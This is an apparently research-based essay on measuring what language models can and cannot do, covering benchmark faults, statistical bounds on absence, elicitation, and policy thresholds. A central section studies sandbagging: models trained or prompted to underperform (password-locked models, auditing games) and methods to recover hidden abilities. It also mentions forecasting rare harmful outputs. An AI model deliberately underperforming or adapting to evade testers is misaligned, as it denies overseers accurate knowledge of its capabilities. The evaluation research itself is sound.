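Perturbing the input can lower a model's accuracy partly because the strange input pushes the model towards one response. When the nouns were removed from MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept 22% of its advantage, but the figure rose to 49% after the researchers corrected for its preference for that answer.

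### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams rely on regularities like this. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions that only someone who understands the concept would answer entirely correctly. The researchers call such a set a *keystone*.

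A keystone is a smallest set of questions about a concept such that any person who answers all of them correctly must interpret the concept correctly. A language model may interpret the concept in a way that no person does, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. This is called *potemkin understanding*.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that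 they didn't.

The study didn't measure how well people do on the same tasks, and only gives examples of mistakes that the researchers think people wouldn't make. People who can define a sonnet often can't write a good one, so some of the gap may exist because using a concept is harder than defining it. Another part of the study avoids this problem by asking each model whether its own examples fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. This difference suggests that not all language models have the problem, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before. The argument about exams doesn't depend on these percentages. A tester who wants to know whether a model can use a concept should test that directly instead of inferring it from a definition.

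### When the test is at fault

A model may fail a new or modified test because the test itself is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rejected that programming benchmark because of leaked answers and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken.

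*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how engineers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. A second engineer checked each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone. On the 642 tasks in the new version, the best agent succeeded 99.4% of the time. Clearer instructions may have made some tasks easier, and later agents may have trained on the public tasks. But with so many faulty tasks, failures on the old version were poor evidence that agents lacked the skill.

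Faults in a benchmark can make scores too low or too high. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the average pass rate on one Terminal-Bench task rose from 5% to 80% after a repair. On another task, it fell from 53% to 37% after the repair of a grader that had been accepting wrong outputs.

A dispute about a test is harder to settle when the test works as its designers intended. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), researchers modified stories that test whether a model can work out what a character believes. Current models handled the changes better than GPT-3 had, but two of them still caused many errors. The researchers suspect that these two changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. As with the letter-string puzzles that required counting, people can disagree about whether picturing the scene is part of the ability or an extra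 demand.

A tester can sometimes find where a model fails by doing part of the task for it. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided tasks about images and videos into steps and gave 12 models the correct answers to the earlier steps. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, success rose from 41% to 72%, so over half of the apparent reasoning errors disappeared. But giving *wrong* answers to the earlier steps also helped 10 of the 12 models on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from seeing how the task divides into steps rather than from the correct answers.

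### Evidence from inside the model

Suppose one program adds numbers and another looks up stored sums. They give the same answers until a tester tries a sum that isn't in the table, but anyone who could read the programs would see the difference. Researchers try to read neural networks in a similar way by looking for *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

The best-understood circuits are in small models trained on clock arithmetic. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a model can represent numbers as angles around a circle and add the angles. This explains how it can correctly answer sums it has never seen, which a table of stored answers could not do. But it isn't always clear whether a model is using a general method or memory. Millière and Rathkopf point to later work that found several circuits in one fully trained network, in some cases a general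 method alongside a cruder one.

Finding a pattern inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by *intervening*. For example, they could record the internal activity that seems to represent the number 24 and insert it while the model is working on 23 + 34. If the output changes from 57 to 58, the model uses that activity as the number in its calculation. If nothing changes, the activity may only accompany the calculation. The logic is the same as in the behavioural test, but researchers change the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Intervening could help with translation, where the behavioural test works poorly.

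Evidence about broader capabilities is weaker. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity separates questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recalling facts. This doesn't establish whether a model reasons through a benchmark or remembers it, because its internal activity could mark a question as calling for reasoning even when the model answers from memory.

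Most companies also don't give outsiders the access these methods need. Even with access, a researcher has to know what computation would count as the capability. That is fairly clear for addition, but researchers don't agree on what reasoning should look like inside a network.

### Whether an unhuman method counts

Some models add numbers by rotating angles around a circle, which is not how people add. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model can't really have a competence if its method differs from the human one. In their view, a model is competent at addition if it has learned a general method, even one no human uses, but not if it has only memorised a huge table of sums. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar case for reasoning, comparing what models do to people's own fast, intuitive thinking.

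Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but not a requirement. They are replying to the objection that human thinking is the right standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Their reply seems right, because otherwise nobody could ever discover a new way of doing something that people already do.

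Mancoridis and colleagues give a better reason to care whether a model's method resembles a human's. When a student passes a game theory exam, the examiner can predict a lot about what else the student can do, because she knows the mistakes people tend to make. She can't make the same predictions about a system that makes different mistakes. Testers therefore need to check more kinds of query before they trust an unhuman method, though this doesn't make the method inferior.

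The dispute is also partly about whether the claim is that a model can do a task or that it understands it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as one route to robust competence, which works through a mental model of how things fit together. On this account, someone can get perfect exam scores without understanding, and some robust competence doesn't depend on mental models at all. A model can add if it reliably gets correct sums by any method, but saying that it understands addition is also a claim about the method.

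A table of memorised answers can be enough to support a narrow claim about results. A table of the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers would leave no new cases of two-digit addition, so Millière and Rathkopf's reason for rejecting tables, that they fail on new cases, would not apply. A model that used this table could add two-digit numbers, just as Kevin could detect forgeries with a rule of thumb that was right about every vase. The model would not be able to add in general, which a tester could find out by asking for 123 + 234.

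## Concluding that a model lacks a capability

A tester can show that a model is able to add by finding one prompt with which it reliably does so. Showing that a model is unable to add is harder. On the existential view, a model lacks an ability only if it doesn't reliably succeed in *any* background conditions, and nobody can try every prompt, tool and budget. Success-rate definitions avoid this asymmetry because they define both presence and absence by the average success rate over a stated set of prompts. But a low average doesn't rule out an unusual prompt that works, which an attacker might find.

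Sometimes we can show that a model lacks a capability without testing it. For example, a model without tools can only guess a random number that somebody picks after its training ends, unless the prompt supplies the number. For most capabilities there is no such argument, and the evidence that a model lacks them is a record of failed attempts.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts under one set of conditions. Its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

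p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 attempts, the bound is about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would succeed at least once in 95% of runs of 100 attempts. So after 100 failures, the tester can't rule out a model that would probably succeed at least once if she ran the test again.

| Attempts, all failed | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the success rate | 31% | 17% | 8.9% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.03% |

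The bounds for 8 to 64 attempts come from *REIN* (2026), which sorts problems by whether a model ever solves them in a fixed number of attempts. It treats a run of failures as evidence of a low success rate, and warns against taking even 64 failures as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Medical researchers have the same problem when a complication hasn't yet occurred in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding there is no risk.

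People can draw wrong conclusions from scores of zero. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method that excludes a mathematics problem if a small model earns no reward on it during a training run. With five runs, the method excluded 218 problems because at least one run had produced no success. In a later test with 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once. Some of these successes may reflect learning, since training was changing the model. But results also differ a lot between tests by chance alone. When the researchers tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, only about 80% of the problems on either list of hard problems were on both.

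The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 100 attempts consist of ten at each of ten problems, and the model either always solves a problem or never does. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the share of problems it can solve is 26%, not 3%. A tester can normally estimate from the results how similar the outcomes are within each problem, but not when every attempt fails. She should then take the estimate from a pilot on easier problems or count each problem once. Extra attempts also can't make up for the wrong choice of problems, as Milletarì and Kundu point out.

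### Rare successes at scale

The difference between a 0% and a 3% success rate matters a great deal if one success could do serious harm and people will make millions of requests.

Suppose a developer expects a million requests and wants at most a 5% chance of any harmful success. The success rate per request must then be below about 5 in 100 million. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which studies how often models reproduce texts from their training data, shows that a 95% chance of seeing an output at least once requires about 3/p samples, where p is the output's probability. The developer would therefore need about 58 million tests without a harmful success, or 58 for every expected request. This is rarely practical, so researchers try to extrapolate from smaller tests.

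#### From a few attempts to many

One kind of extrapolation uses a few attempts at each problem to predict the results of many. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts at each problem determine pass@k only up to k = n, apart from some exceptional cases. Predicting pass@k for larger k requires an assumption about how success rates vary between problems. For example, if a model attempts each problem once and half of the attempts succeed, it might solve every problem half the time or always solve the same half of the problems. These two cases have very different pass@4 scores, and testing more problems once each can't show which is true.

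Singh and Singh tested how much this matters using public results in which older Llama models had made 10,000 attempts at each problem. They examined what could be inferred from 16 attempts per problem about the share still unsolved after 1,000. Even with unlimited problems, the highest share that fit the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. In a set of 140 programming problems, 87 were never solved in 10,000 attempts. The estimated share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 71% if the success rate on those 87 was exactly zero, and 68% if it was very small but positive.

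#### From a few requests to many

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated to more requests instead of more attempts. They wanted to forecast, from a test with hundreds of requests, whether any of tens of thousands would get dangerous chemical or biological information out of a model. An ordinary test gives only a zero for each failure. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so the researchers could calculate how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful answer, even if that answer never appeared. Their method has four steps:

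1. Calculate this probability, p, for every test request, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

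With 900 test requests, the method forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, it was this accurate 72% of the time. It underestimated the probability 34% of the time. The overall risk could be high even when no single request was likely to work, because many small probabilities add up.

These results are encouraging, but they cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while popular models receive billions. The forecasts also depend on the ten most dangerous requests in the test and assume that later requests will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The method therefore gives a better estimate of what ordinary use will produce than of what a determined person can extract.

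### Elicitation as a search

These bounds and forecasts apply only to the conditions of the test. A thousand failures with one prompt don't show that the model would fail with another. The tester therefore has to search for the conditions in which the model performs best, a process called *elicitation*. Each change to the conditions can remove certain causes of failure.

| What the tester changes | Causes of failure this can remove |
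|---|---|
| Wording and answer format | The model misreads the request, or the grader rejects its format |
| Solved examples | The model attempts the wrong task |
| Reasoning and token budget | The model has too little computation or runs out of tokens |
| Tools and scaffold | The model lacks a side skill, such as exact arithmetic |
| Number of attempts, with a way to pick the best | The model succeeds only rarely |
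| Light fine-tuning | The model refuses, or has habits that no known prompt changes |

She needs to combine these changes because none replaces the others. Fine-tuning, for instance, doesn't show what a model could do with a better scaffold. She should also have a person or a stronger model try the task in the same environment to check that the test can be passed. If they fail too, the environment may be broken.

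If an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from a large collection and none works, the rule of three lets her be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the prompts in the collection would work. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and may find it somewhere she didn't look.

An evaluator has better evidence that a model lacks a capability when the model also fails at easier versions of the task. A model that can't find a simple flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to have a hidden ability to find subtle ones in a large program. If the success condition is all-or-nothing, a model that completes nine steps out of ten gets the same score of zero as a model that completes none, but a small improvement in the prompt might be enough for it to pass.

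### Fine-tuning as evidence

Fine-tuning is a small amount of further training on a chosen task. The result is usually considered a new model, so its success doesn't count directly as the original model's success. CAMA's proponents still treat it as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, provided the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

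A few training examples can't contain much information. Suppose a model fails to translate 5,000 French words, and a tester then fine-tunes it on ten of them with their English translations. If it can now translate the other 4,990, it must have learned them earlier, since the ten examples don't contain them. The fine-tuning only got it to use what it already knew. If she had trained it on all 5,000 pairs, the same success would show only that the model could learn the words.

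*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) applies the same reasoning to prompts. It defines a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary doesn't count as reasonable. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, which is suitable for a model that people can use only through a company's website. If the parameters are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, so a claim that it lacks a dangerous capability should account for what fine-tuning could bring out.

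Light fine-tuning can teach a model something small, such as one fact or a simple rule for rearranging letters. Success after light fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that the model already had an ability only if that ability is much larger than anything the examples could have taught.

#### Measuring the distance

No sharp line divides a little training from a lot, so researchers measure how far a model is from showing an ability.

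| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Demonstrations needed before the score rises | A long worked solution contains far more information than one letter |
| Compute | Computation used for fine-tuning | Some training methods are more efficient than others |
| Bits | Information the parameters absorb from the examples | There is no agreed number that separates old abilities from new ones |
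| Length of an optimised prompt | Artificial tokens needed to bring out the behaviour | The search may miss a shorter prompt |

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the measure in bits. Before training, a latent ability and an absent one can look the same because the model fails in both cases, but they differ in how fast the model improves during training. When the model first sees each training example, the tester records the surprisal of the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. She adds up these values and subtracts the fully trained model's total on the same examples.

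Suppose the examples are 1,000 questions with four options each. The model starts by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and ends by giving each right answer a probability of 0.9, with a loss of 0.15 bits. Its scores before and after training are the same whether it reaches that level after ten questions or only after 800, but the amount of information it absorbs is different. If it takes ten questions, the model has absorbed about 18 bits, so the training probably brought out something already there. If it takes 800, the model has absorbed about 1,480 bits, and the training probably taught it much of what it now knows.

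Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures distance without changing the parameters. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Nordby inserts extra lists that don't correspond to any word, called a *soft prompt*, and adjusts their numbers by the same method that developers use to train models. If L(n) is the model's error on the task with the best soft prompt of n artificial tokens, and T is the error the tester will accept, the distance is

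C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

Nordby tried this on small models. In a model with 410 million parameters, one artificial token cut the error in repeating a single token from 19.8 to 0.16, and four cut it to almost zero. The model needed up to 64 artificial tokens to repeat a string of nine tokens about as accurately. As a control, Nordby looked for soft prompts that would improve the model's prediction of ordinary text from its training data, but even 64 artificial tokens didn't help.

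This automates the search for a prompt, though only for people with access to the parameters. The search can still settle on a mediocre prompt, and Nordby acknowledges that the result depends on the training settings. Nordby therefore goes too far in arguing that a soft prompt can bring out any capability the model has because the same method trains both the prompt and the model. A long enough soft prompt could also contain part of the answer, as a dictionary does.

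### Hiding a known ability and trying to recover it

When a tester searches for an ability and doesn't find it, they need to know how often the same search would miss an ability that is present. Researchers study this by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether various methods recover it. They do this partly because models may perform below their ability on tests, called *sandbagging*, either as a strategy of their own or because somebody trained or told them to.

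#### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well at a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could use the password to confirm that the models still had the ability. They then tried to recover it without the password, in models with about seven billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred solutions, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on solutions from one subject also recovered performance in others, even when the subjects had different passwords.

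Two other methods were less reliable. Training on a weaker model's solutions made the locked models better than that model but often left them well below their real ability, however many solutions they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 safety evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, recovered most of the ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. These weaknesses are serious because a tester who suspects that a model exceeds human experts may have no good solutions to train it on.

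*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods. It found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering the model's internal activity could not, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

#### The auditing games

In these studies, the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, withheld that information from the testers. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits. Another team had to work out which models were underperforming.

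The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two correctly, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

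But fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a task from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Fine-tuning on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't recover the ability. The testers still misclassified models, partly because fine-tuning on a correct solution sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because she can use the higher score in either case.

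#### Recovery from inside the model

Le and colleagues revisited the finding that steering fails. They recorded a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and took the average difference as a direction, v. While the model was underperforming, they replaced its activity h at a few layers with

h − (h · v)v + t*v

where h · v is how far the activity currently lies along the direction, and t* is how far it lies there when the model answers honestly. Earlier attempts had added a fixed amount instead. In one model that the researchers examined closely, accuracy hardly changed until the activity had moved about 60% of the way to its honest value, and then it rose sharply. This would explain why smaller pushes had failed.

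They tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the suppressed and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Changing the activity along a random direction recovered nothing. On three models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models altered by circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts internal activity again at every step.

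These percentages overstate how useful the method would be in a real test, because it needs examples of the model answering honestly, and a tester who can get those already knows that the model has the ability. The method becomes useful when she can get honest answers on one subject but not on another. A direction found using school science questions did recover withheld knowledge about hazardous subjects. But a direction found using models that had been told to underperform didn't work on models trained to do so, so she would also need to know which kind of underperformance she was testing for.

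Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, had some success with larger models. They compared how *attention heads*, the components that pass information between tokens, worked together when four models answered honestly and when the models followed instructions to underperform. They recovered part of the lost performance by switching off the heads whose connections had weakened the most, which reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models answered honestly. Switching off random heads recovered less. This method also starts from examples of honest answers.

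#### From artificial cases to real ones

The experiments support using fine-tuning in any serious search. If training on good solutions doesn't raise the score, the model is unlikely to have an ability hidden the way Le and colleagues hid it. Fine-tuning recovered the ability in all eleven of their models, but by the same statistics as before, eleven successes without a miss are compatible with a method that misses up to 24% of hidden abilities. If a tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model has an ability, and her search would miss it 24% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability only to 0.19.

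Even that calculation is valid only if the eleven models are typical of real cases, which is doubtful for several reasons. Researchers trained the models to have a simple switch, while a real model's performance may depend on its situation in more complicated ways. The researchers had often trained the hidden skill too, which probably made it easier to bring out. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into very small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, while many of the tasks that worry safety researchers are open-ended.

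Underperformance could also be easier to detect in real cases, because a model that decides to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the models in the auditing games had no need to reason about it. But a model that decides to underperform might also adapt to the tester's methods. The experiments can't show which is more likely or provide an estimate of how often real models underperform.

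### What a claim of absence should state

Since nobody can try every condition, a defensible claim describes a search and what it failed to find. Here is an imaginary example:

*Two engineers spent 200 hours trying to get the model to do this kind of task. They tried 40 prompts, gave it tools and fine-tuned it on 16 expert solutions. They then took the most promising set-up and ran it on 300 new tasks, with five attempts at each and up to two million tokens per attempt. It solved none. With 95% confidence, it would solve fewer than 1% of such tasks under these conditions. The result covers methods known in December 2026.*

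Describing the engineers' effort lets readers compare the engineers with the people they are worried about. Two hundred hours may be more than any ordinary user would spend, but much less than a government could. The token budget helps readers make the same comparison. If the success rate on easier tasks was still rising at two million tokens, a wealthier attacker might succeed where the engineers failed.

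The 1% figure accounts for chance in the choice of the 300 tasks, but not for a prompt or training method that the engineers missed. No formula gives a margin for that, but they could estimate one by hiding a known ability in a similar model and asking a separate team to find it with the same time and methods. They could also test the model with more help than real users will have, so that its failure is still evidence that it lacks the capability even if somebody later finds a slightly better method.

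A claim that a model lacks a capability needs a date because elicitation methods improve even when the model's parameters stay the same. A new scaffold or prompt could bring out an ability that the engineers missed, and on the existential view the model would have had it all along. This matters most for models with public parameters, since the developer can't withdraw them and people can keep searching for new elicitation methods indefinitely.

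## Setting the threshold and reporting the verdict

Suppose a test shows that a model fixes 86% of software bugs, give or take a few points. Whether the model "can fix bugs" then depends on what success rate is enough, and no definition of capability supplies a number that suits every use. CAMA and the existential view require a model to succeed "reliably" but don't specify a rate. Wang and colleagues set their threshold at one success in eight, which was reasonable for an experiment on algebra but would be far too low for a bank.

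### How the use sets the bar

Suppose a company wants a model to fix bugs without anyone checking its work. A correct fix saves an engineer one hour, and a wrong one costs four hours to find and undo. If p is the success rate, the average gain per bug is p − 4(1 − p) hours, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. In general, if a success is worth v and a failure costs c, using the model pays when

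p > c / (v + c)

Now suppose an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each fix and always notices the wrong ones. A correct fix then saves 45 minutes and a wrong one wastes 15, so the threshold falls from 80% to 25%. The same model could be good enough for the second company but not for the first.

The threshold changes much more when the outcome depends on a series of attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts needs a success rate of only 0.07% per attempt for an even chance of at least one working exploit. An agent that makes the same bank transfer 100 times a month needs a success rate of about 99.95% to have a 95% chance of a month without failures (a pass^100 of 0.95).

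An agent working unattended also faces conditions that simple tests leave out. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task and sometimes made their tools fail, as happens when a server times out. The failures barely changed the share of tasks that agents passed at least once, but they reduced the share passed all three times by up to 24 percentage points. A company that tests an agent only with reliable tools could therefore overestimate how well the agent will do unattended.

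Some failures are too serious to average with other results. In *Claw-Eval*, an agent that takes a forbidden action gets a score of zero for that attempt, however well it did everything else. A tester can also set a separate limit on how often such actions occur, such as one in 10,000 attempts.

### What the two errors cost

Once the bar is fixed, the tester has to decide how sure she must be that the model clears it. She can make two errors: announcing that the model has the capability when it doesn't, at a cost of A, or announcing that it lacks the capability when it has it, at a cost of B. If q is the probability, given the results, that the model clears the bar, then "has it" is the cheaper announcement on average when

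q > A / (A + B)

For unattended bank transfers, wrongly reporting that a model has the capability might be nine times as bad as wrongly reporting that it lacks it. The tester should then report that the model has the capability only if q, the probability that it does, is above 90%. For help with biological weapons, overlooking the capability is worse than a false alarm. If it would be 99 times as bad, she should treat the model as having the capability once q exceeds 1%.

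People rarely know exactly how much harm each kind of wrong verdict would do, and they disagree about it. A company that wants to sell a model and a person living near a laboratory that might misuse it will weigh a missed danger differently. But testers who refuse to estimate these harms still assume some ratio between them, because any rule for turning results into verdicts implies one.

### A worked example

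Suppose a tester wants to check whether a model can fix reported bugs in unfamiliar Python projects. The tester chooses 40 projects that appeared after the model's training ended, and five bugs from each. A fix passes if it makes the tests for that bug succeed without breaking any others. The model gets one attempt per bug, with a fixed prompt, a token budget and a terminal without internet access. The 80% threshold comes from the company that doesn't check fixes, and the tester agrees to report that the model has the capability only if the whole 95% interval lies above it.

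The model fixes 172 of the 200 bugs, or 86%. If the bugs were independent, the 95% interval would be 81% to 91%, and the model would meet the threshold.

But bugs from the same project share code and style. If results within a project have a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2 and the interval widens to 79% to 93%. That range includes rates below the bar, so the tester can report the interval but can't conclude from it that the model's true rate clears the bar.

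| Statement | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The model fixed 172 of these 200 bugs | Yes |
| It fixes most bugs of this kind under these conditions | Yes, since even 79% is well over half |
| It fixes at least 80% of them | Probably, but not at the agreed level of confidence |
| It fixes fewer than 80% of them | No, since most of the interval is above 80% |
| It would fix the same 172 bugs again | No, since it had one attempt at each |
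| It can fix bugs in Java projects | No, since nobody tested it on Java |

The third statement shows that the rule for the verdict includes a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the tester starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The probability that the true rate is above 80% is then about 98% if she ignores the shared projects and 93% if she allows for them. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above 80% means requiring that probability to be about 97.5%, which makes sense if a mistaken "has it" is 39 times as bad as a mistaken "lacks it". If it is only nine times as bad, 93% is enough, and the same 172 passes justify the opposite verdict.

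More evidence might settle the matter. If the pass rate stayed at 86%, testing another 60 bugs from 12 new projects would raise the lower end of the interval to just over 80%. The tester should decide on any such extension before she sees the first results. If she adds projects only when a model narrowly misses the threshold, and stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, she will pass too many models whose true pass rate is too low.

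### The case for a profile without a verdict

Some of this difficulty disappears if the tester doesn't announce a verdict. A bar at 80% separates a model that fixes 79% of bugs from one that fixes 81%, a difference hardly any user would notice, and groups the second with a model that fixes 99%. There may also be no correct verdict for a model near the bar, because "reliably" is vague in the way "bald" is, and we don't expect research to find the exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

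A *graded profile* reports success rates with their intervals, broken down by the conditions and kinds of task that matter to users. It serves users with different thresholds better than a single verdict does. Suppose that, in the example, the model fixed 96 of the 100 bugs that involved a single file and 76 of the 100 that involved several. The company that doesn't check fixes could give the model only the single-file bugs. The company that checks every fix, with its bar of 25%, could use the model for both kinds.

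The best argument for a verdict is that many decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether or not to release a model. If nobody sets a threshold beforehand, the developer can look at the profile and decide that whatever the model achieved was acceptable. That is a reason to set a threshold in advance when a decision depends on it, but not to withhold the profile. A tester who publishes the profile along with the threshold lets readers for whom errors have different consequences apply their own thresholds.

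### How official thresholds are worded and tested

Developers of the most advanced models have to make such decisions about dangerous capabilities and may have to act on undecided results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical level for hacking.

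OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could create new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the 2025 framework remains the foundation of its approach.

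A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion about Astra on preliminary tests and expert judgement. It then tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

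Acting on "cannot rule out" is reasonable when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, and it serves as a safety margin. But the announcement included no scores, success rates, numbers of attempts or elicitation methods, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence OpenAI needs to reach this conclusion. The company has also listed sandbagging as a problem it is still developing evaluations for.

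The wording of the thresholds is also open to dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, objected that the High level for biological and chemical weapons doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also objected that the High level for hacking requires a model to automate the work, although a model might make human hackers much more effective before it can do that. Both objections concern what people can do with a model, which tests of the model alone don't measure.

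#### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and that companies can use it to comply with the AI Act. The rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

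The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice covers models that could pose risks to society as a whole. It leaves each developer to set its own thresholds by defining levels of risk in terms of capabilities. These levels must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

| Subject | What the code requires or suggests |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art methods that make underestimation and sandbagging less likely, match what the relevant attackers could do, and match the tools the model is expected to have in use |
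| Repetition | Provide enough computing power for long runs and re-runs. Large samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under varied conditions are examples of how to show that results are accurate |
| Margin | Leave a safety margin that allows for imperfect elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and later gains in capability |
| Reporting | Describe how testers ran, scored and elicited each evaluation, and supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each |

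The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations but doesn't specify a number of attempts, a confidence level or the size of the margin. This flexibility is sensible for a document that covers both hacking and manipulation, but two developers could follow the code and reach different verdicts on the same model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation requirement with what developers reported, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But many attackers could try far more than five times.

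#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives numbers for one threshold, for automating AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as reached if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to be 81-fold.

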